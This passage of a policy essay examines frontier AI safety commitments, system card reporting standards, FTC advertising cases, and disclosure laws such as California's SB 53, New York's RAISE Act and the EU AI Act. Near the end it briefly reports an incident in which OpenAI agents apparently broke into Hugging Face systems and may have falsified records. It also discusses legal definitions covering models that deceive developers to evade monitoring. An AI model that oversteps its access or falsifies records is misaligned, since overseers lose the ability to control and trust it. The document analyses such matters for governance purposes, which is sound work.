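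Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave a company a reason not to declare that its model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it could force the company to pause. Anthropic had to make such a judgement on 10 February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like, and it still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

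Critics answer that a promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep. They argue that by pausing, Anthropic would have shown governments and other companies that it took the danger seriously, while publishing a report that the risk is high but the release is justified will get much less attention. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some critics said that people had made career decisions based on them.

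Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, led the rewrite. He regards the original policy as a first attempt that people should have expected to change a great deal, and in his 2024 paper he suggested including escape clauses. This is a fair defence of his own record, but as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic had let many people believe its promise was firmer than it was.

After some hesitation, Williams and Freund support the change, because they think an honest account of what the company will do is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the addition of a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. They would have liked more firm promises, such as minimum spending on those goals.

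Admitting that a promise is weak is an improvement, but it doesn't replace a strong promise. The worry about competitors is real, but if every company uses it to justify going ahead, nobody will stop. Anthropic also still evaluates much of its own work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company declared one safety goal complete, which was to build an automated way to find jailbreaks that would match all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The goal was specific enough to check, but Anthropic did the checking itself. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, which would help if it used that power regularly.

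On 30 November 2026, after Anthropic had dropped the promise, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so again.

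### When a warning is also an advertisement

A company that calls its model dangerous also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. This gives people a reason to check the warning, but not to assume it is false, because a true warning can be good advertising too. Four kinds of evidence can help people check it.

Independent testers can check whether a model does what the company says. Glasswing's partners are only partly independent, since Anthropic decides who gets the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors needn't fear losing it if they published unflattering results. AISI is more independent because it is a public body, though it too needs access to unreleased models.

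In April, Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted by Willison). OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra five months later fits that prediction. A date and a named test would have made the prediction more informative, because "not long" could mean three months or three years.

A company that gives up sales probably believes its own warning, although it could still be mistaken. This inference holds only if the company loses revenue, and restricting Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic little if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic could have made its motive clearer by announcing which safeguards had to be ready before general release, and then releasing the model when they were.

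The delay in November shows how hard such losses are to measure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing "costly delays", but HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that the company's shares were up 8%. At a market value of around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $100 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that Anthropic delayed training to please investors, but it does mean that lost sales alone are no longer enough to show that the company made a sacrifice.

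If other researchers get similar results with their own models, a company's warning about its model's abilities no longer depends on the company's word. The groups that recreated GPT-2 confirmed that OpenAI had described a real ability, but they also made withholding the model less useful. The same applies to the small models that found some of the software flaws Mythos Preview had found. If they can find such flaws in complete programs, Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, but attackers already have tools that can do part of its work, and software makers have less time to fix the flaws.

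## Disclosure rules and laws

In the United States, a company must have evidence for its claims about what an AI product can do before it advertises them, but it does not need comparable proof that a powerful model is safe before releasing it. State laws now require the largest developers to publish how they assess the dangers.

### Evidence for advertising claims

The US Federal Trade Commission polices advertising. Under its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, anyone must have competent and reliable evidence before making an objective claim about a product. Claims about health or safety need scientific evidence.

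ANA (2024), a trade association for advertisers, lists six factors that determine how much evidence a claim needs: the type of product, the type of claim, how much consumers gain if the claim is true, how hard the evidence is to get, what happens if the claim is false, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. The experts' view usually matters most. The factors about consequences correspond to *F* and *M* in the earlier formula, since they compare the harm from a false claim with the loss from suppressing a true one.

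Under the FTC's policy statement, an advertiser that says "tests prove" must have at least as much evidence as those words suggest. The statement adds that an advertisement can imply more than it says, so a developer that prints a true benchmark score under the words "your new programmer" might also need evidence that its product can do a programmer's work.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised documents including "ironclad" demand letters, according to the Federal Register's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer, or hired lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC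 claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the product's limitations and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional.

The missing test would not have been hard to run. DoNotPay could have mixed its letters with letters written by lawyers and paid other lawyers to grade them without knowing which were which.

In April 2025, the FTC made a similar complaint against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The agency said the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, and that its model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Guessing would be about 50% accurate on an even mix of human and AI text. Even if the detector was 98% accurate on academic essays, the advertisement didn't limit the claim to them.

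These cases put the burden of proof on the seller, but only for claims the seller makes. Under this rule, a developer that says nothing about whether its model could help hackers needs no evidence on the subject, so that information has to be required separately.

### What a system card should state

Developers publish most of their safety tests in system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in these documents, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover how clearly a developer reports a test, not how good the test was.

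The first five rows below follow STREAM. The last goes further, because the checklist doesn't ask who paid outside testers.

| What the card should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and which safeguards were on | The public may get a different version, and filters can make a capable model look harmless |
| The elicitation effort: tools, instructions and token budget | A low score may mean that the testers didn't try very hard |
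| How well people did on the same questions, and who they were | A score of 60% means something different if experts get 30% than if they get 90% |
| The number of runs and the margin of error | A small gap between two models may be luck |
| The result that would have changed the decision, and whether the developer chose it in advance | Without one, almost any score can fit the conclusion |
| Outside testers' access, time and payment, and who could edit their findings | Testers who saw little, or who need another contract, may miss or play down a problem |

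A card can meet all of these and still mislead if the developer leaves out tests with unfavorable results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a broader proposal for reporting tests, therefore also includes questions about unreported evaluations and earlier versions of the model. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of producing a reassuring result on any one test. If the developer runs five independent tests and publishes only the most reassuring result, the chance of a reassuring card is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

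### How published cards score

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. No test in the Opus 4 card even partly met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini card more than 5 of 19. A card that combined the best practices from each could have at least partly met 16 of the 23. None of the cards gave an example question, fully described the elicitation or specified a concrete result that would have refuted its conclusions.

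These omissions can change what a reader concludes. The o3 card reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked a single answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The card named the format OpenAI had used, but a reader wouldn't have known that this format might hide an improvement.

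The Gemini card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. One of those human scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison somewhat favors Gemini. Even so, knowing that Gemini performs about as well as an expert is much more useful than knowing that it outperforms the previous Gemini.

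The study covers only three cards, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, so the typical card at the time was probably worse. All three assessors also helped write STREAM, so they aren't neutral judges of whether its criteria matter. But they invited the companies to object before settling the scores. The cards came out before the standard did, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke a promise.

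In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the documents for 50 models with an automated system that cost less than $3 to run. Most providers scored below 60%, while xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%. Some of the problem was inconsistent labeling, since information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings in about 100 documents.

A company can score well for documentation even if experts think poorly of its safety work. A regulator that counted headings would have ranked xAI among the best, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the index covers risk assessment, governance and documented harms as well as documents.

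### Details that are dangerous or secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full description of a bioweapons test could teach readers about bioweapons, and an account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers sometimes withhold chemical and biological results entirely.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer leaves the hazardous details out of the public card, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the card. Outsiders can then rely on someone other than the developer, provided the independent body has enough time and access to find a mistake.

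Most of what the cards omit isn't hazardous. Disclosing the number of test runs or the qualifications of the human experts wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. An example question from a private set may need some redaction, but it gives away little and shows whether the test is about looking up facts or planning an attack. Elicitation is the hardest case, because the instructions that get the best performance out of a model for a tester may do the same for a criminal. A card could still give the token budget and the type of tools without printing the instructions.

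Commercial secrecy is a different problem because the company decides what counts as a secret and also gains from hiding bad results. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether a redaction hid a bad test result instead of a trade secret.

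Outside assessors can see more than a published card contains, but someone has to decide what they may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers outsiders working inside AI companies, recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly and a guarantee that the developer can't block findings. It acknowledges that detailed reports are more likely to expose vulnerabilities and may discourage companies from taking part. Its precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. OpenAI kept more control over the Hugging Face investigators' report.

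### California's veto and the law that followed

The California bill SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi writes that the safeguards requirement mostly meant having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He accepted that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. He also objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, according to Legal Dive. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, denied that it lacked an empirical basis. In his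 statement on the California State Senate's website, he added that companies now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

Newsom's demand was reasonable, but he didn't say what the analysis would have to find. He might have accepted a trend in test scores, or he might have wanted measurements of harm. Without a stated standard, neither Wiener nor his opponents could have shown whether the evidence was sufficient.

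When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he would work with Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised it, and other researchers to analyse advanced models and their risks (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)). The resulting working group published its final report in June 2025. The report drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling, according to a California State Assembly committee. The group recommended more disclosure, outside checks on developers' claims, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Like the researchers who had proposed 15 evidence-seeking measures, the group responded to weak evidence by recommending ways to collect more.

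SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, puts many of those recommendations into law. Another analysis by the California State Assembly calls it "much narrower" than SB 1047. It has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and explain how it uses national, international and industry standards
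- publish a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days
- send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company
- protect whistleblowers

AGORA's *California SB 53* adds that violations carry civil penalties. The law doesn't require a company to show that its model is safe, or let the state stop a release because the evidence is weak. It also doesn't directly require outside tests, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. A company must say how it uses outside testers, but it can comply even if it hardly uses them.

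SB 53 also sets its threshold by computing power, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047's focus on large models. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because missing a small but dangerous model is a less serious fault in a law that mainly gathers information about the biggest developers than in one meant to prevent catastrophes.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) that was stricter than California's law. It would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and to take steps to prevent an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. That version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend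 the general business law* (2026), instead requires public summaries of the assessments and their results. Each large developer sets out its safeguards in its own framework, which it must then follow.

Losing the replication rule matters more for evidence than losing the safeguards rule. An investigator needs the full record, not just a summary of the company's conclusions, to find out whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testers stopped early.

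| Law | Trigger for the main duties | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Information | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Information | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Information, and audits of compliance from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
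| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Information, and a case that the developer has assessed and reduced the risks | In force |

None of these laws requires a government to prove harm before the duties apply. The American laws require disclosure, and their main duties depend on a company's size and computing power, not its test results.

To prepare for the act, New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The largest developers will therefore probably worry more about publicity than about the fine.

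The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to the California and New York laws, but with the addition of independent audits of safety compliance. Such an audit can establish whether a company followed its safety framework, but not whether the framework was good enough.

The EU comes closest to requiring proof of safety. Its AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and from August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

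The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to define acceptable risk in advance, go ahead only if a model meets that definition, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way. Each developer still writes its own definition of acceptable risk, so it is proving safety by its own standard, though a regulator can question it.

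The three state laws may not last in their present form. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026) describes an order by President Trump that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state rules on AI. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the states' frontier safety laws with national rules and add reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that after Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, one of the bill's two authors began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The bill was still a proposal at the start of December.

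### What counts as an incident

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they know of one or have good reason to believe it has happened. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody steals, changes or gets into a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
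- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It also limits the term to certain causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

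If a thief copied the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft under this definition until somebody was hurt, by which time the warning would be much less useful.

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. It caused no known injuries, so it was probably reportable only as deception, if at all. The two investigations disagreed about how far the agents had falsified records, and OpenAI would also have had to accept that the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could honestly have concluded that it had nothing to report. If the incident was reportable, and the reporting period began when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California.

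Near misses in aviation are more common than crashes and often have the same causes, so regulators collect reports of them. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission or somebody steals its weights, even if no one is harmed.

### Objections to disclosure laws

Critics worry that companies will comply formally without changing their practices. New York's law guards against this by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibiting them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that regulators can also use the published documents as a record if a safety claim later turns out to be wrong.

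Both defences work only if the documents are specific. The law may reward vagueness, because a company can hardly break a promise of "appropriate safeguards" the way it could break a promise to delay release if a model passes a named test. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so this law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause. Regulators could reduce the vagueness by requiring each framework to name its tests and pass marks.

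The standard for statements about risk is also looser than the one for advertising. An advertiser must have evidence before making a claim, but New York excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. It would be strange to require better evidence for a claim that a chatbot writes good contracts than for a claim that a model won't help terrorists. But the FTC's demand for scientific evidence should still apply when a company uses a safety claim to sell a product.

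Newsom's complaint about computing power is partly right. The computing power used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. It also leaves out the computing power used when people run the model, which made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests. The FRONTIER Act would instead base obligations on what a system can do, but a law that applies only to models with a dangerous ability depends on someone testing for that ability first. Computing power is easier to measure and is known before release, so it makes sense as a trigger for reporting and testing. Stricter duties, such as limits on release, should depend on the test results.

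A June 2026 draft of the federal legislation would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Licensing helps if the regulator actually withdraws licences. A better arrangement would let the regulator choose the auditor and bill the company, so that the company couldn't pick a lenient one.

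New York is also setting up a public research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre won't depend on audit fees, but it should name its donors, because money from AI companies would create the same conflict of interest as audit fees.

The worry about small firms applies less to these laws. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that frontier developers below the $500 million revenue line only have to provide a basic report on each model and give notice of critical incidents. The report covers things like the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Businesses that only buy ordinary AI tools aren't developers under the act. For large companies, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* predicts that each additional report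 on internal use will cost little once the system is running, but it didn't measure the costs.

The revenue threshold also creates the opposite problem, because it exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the most informative disclosure duties. A law could require any developer whose model met a specified test for danger to publish the results, and a public body could pay for the test if the company couldn't.

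### Whether disclosure has improved the evidence

The best evidence that disclosure helps comes from individual cases. The o3 card stated which version of the virology test OpenAI had used, so outsiders could work out why two models with the same score might not be equally capable. Critics of the claims about Claude Mythos Preview relied on Anthropic's own test results. In both cases, readers used details the company had published to correct an impression the headline result had given them. No law like SB 53 or the RAISE Act required the companies to publish those particular figures.

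The laws are too new to judge. California's has been in force for less than a year, and companies were already publishing frameworks and system cards before it passed. A fair test would score system cards from before and after 2026 against the same checklist, including cards from companies the laws don't cover. If reporting improved equally at covered and uncovered companies, the laws probably weren't the reason.

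Incident reports will take longer to help outsiders. New York exempts them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, combined information, in annual reports starting in 2028. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more incidents, but to interpret the totals, outsiders will need a denominator, such as how heavily people used the models.
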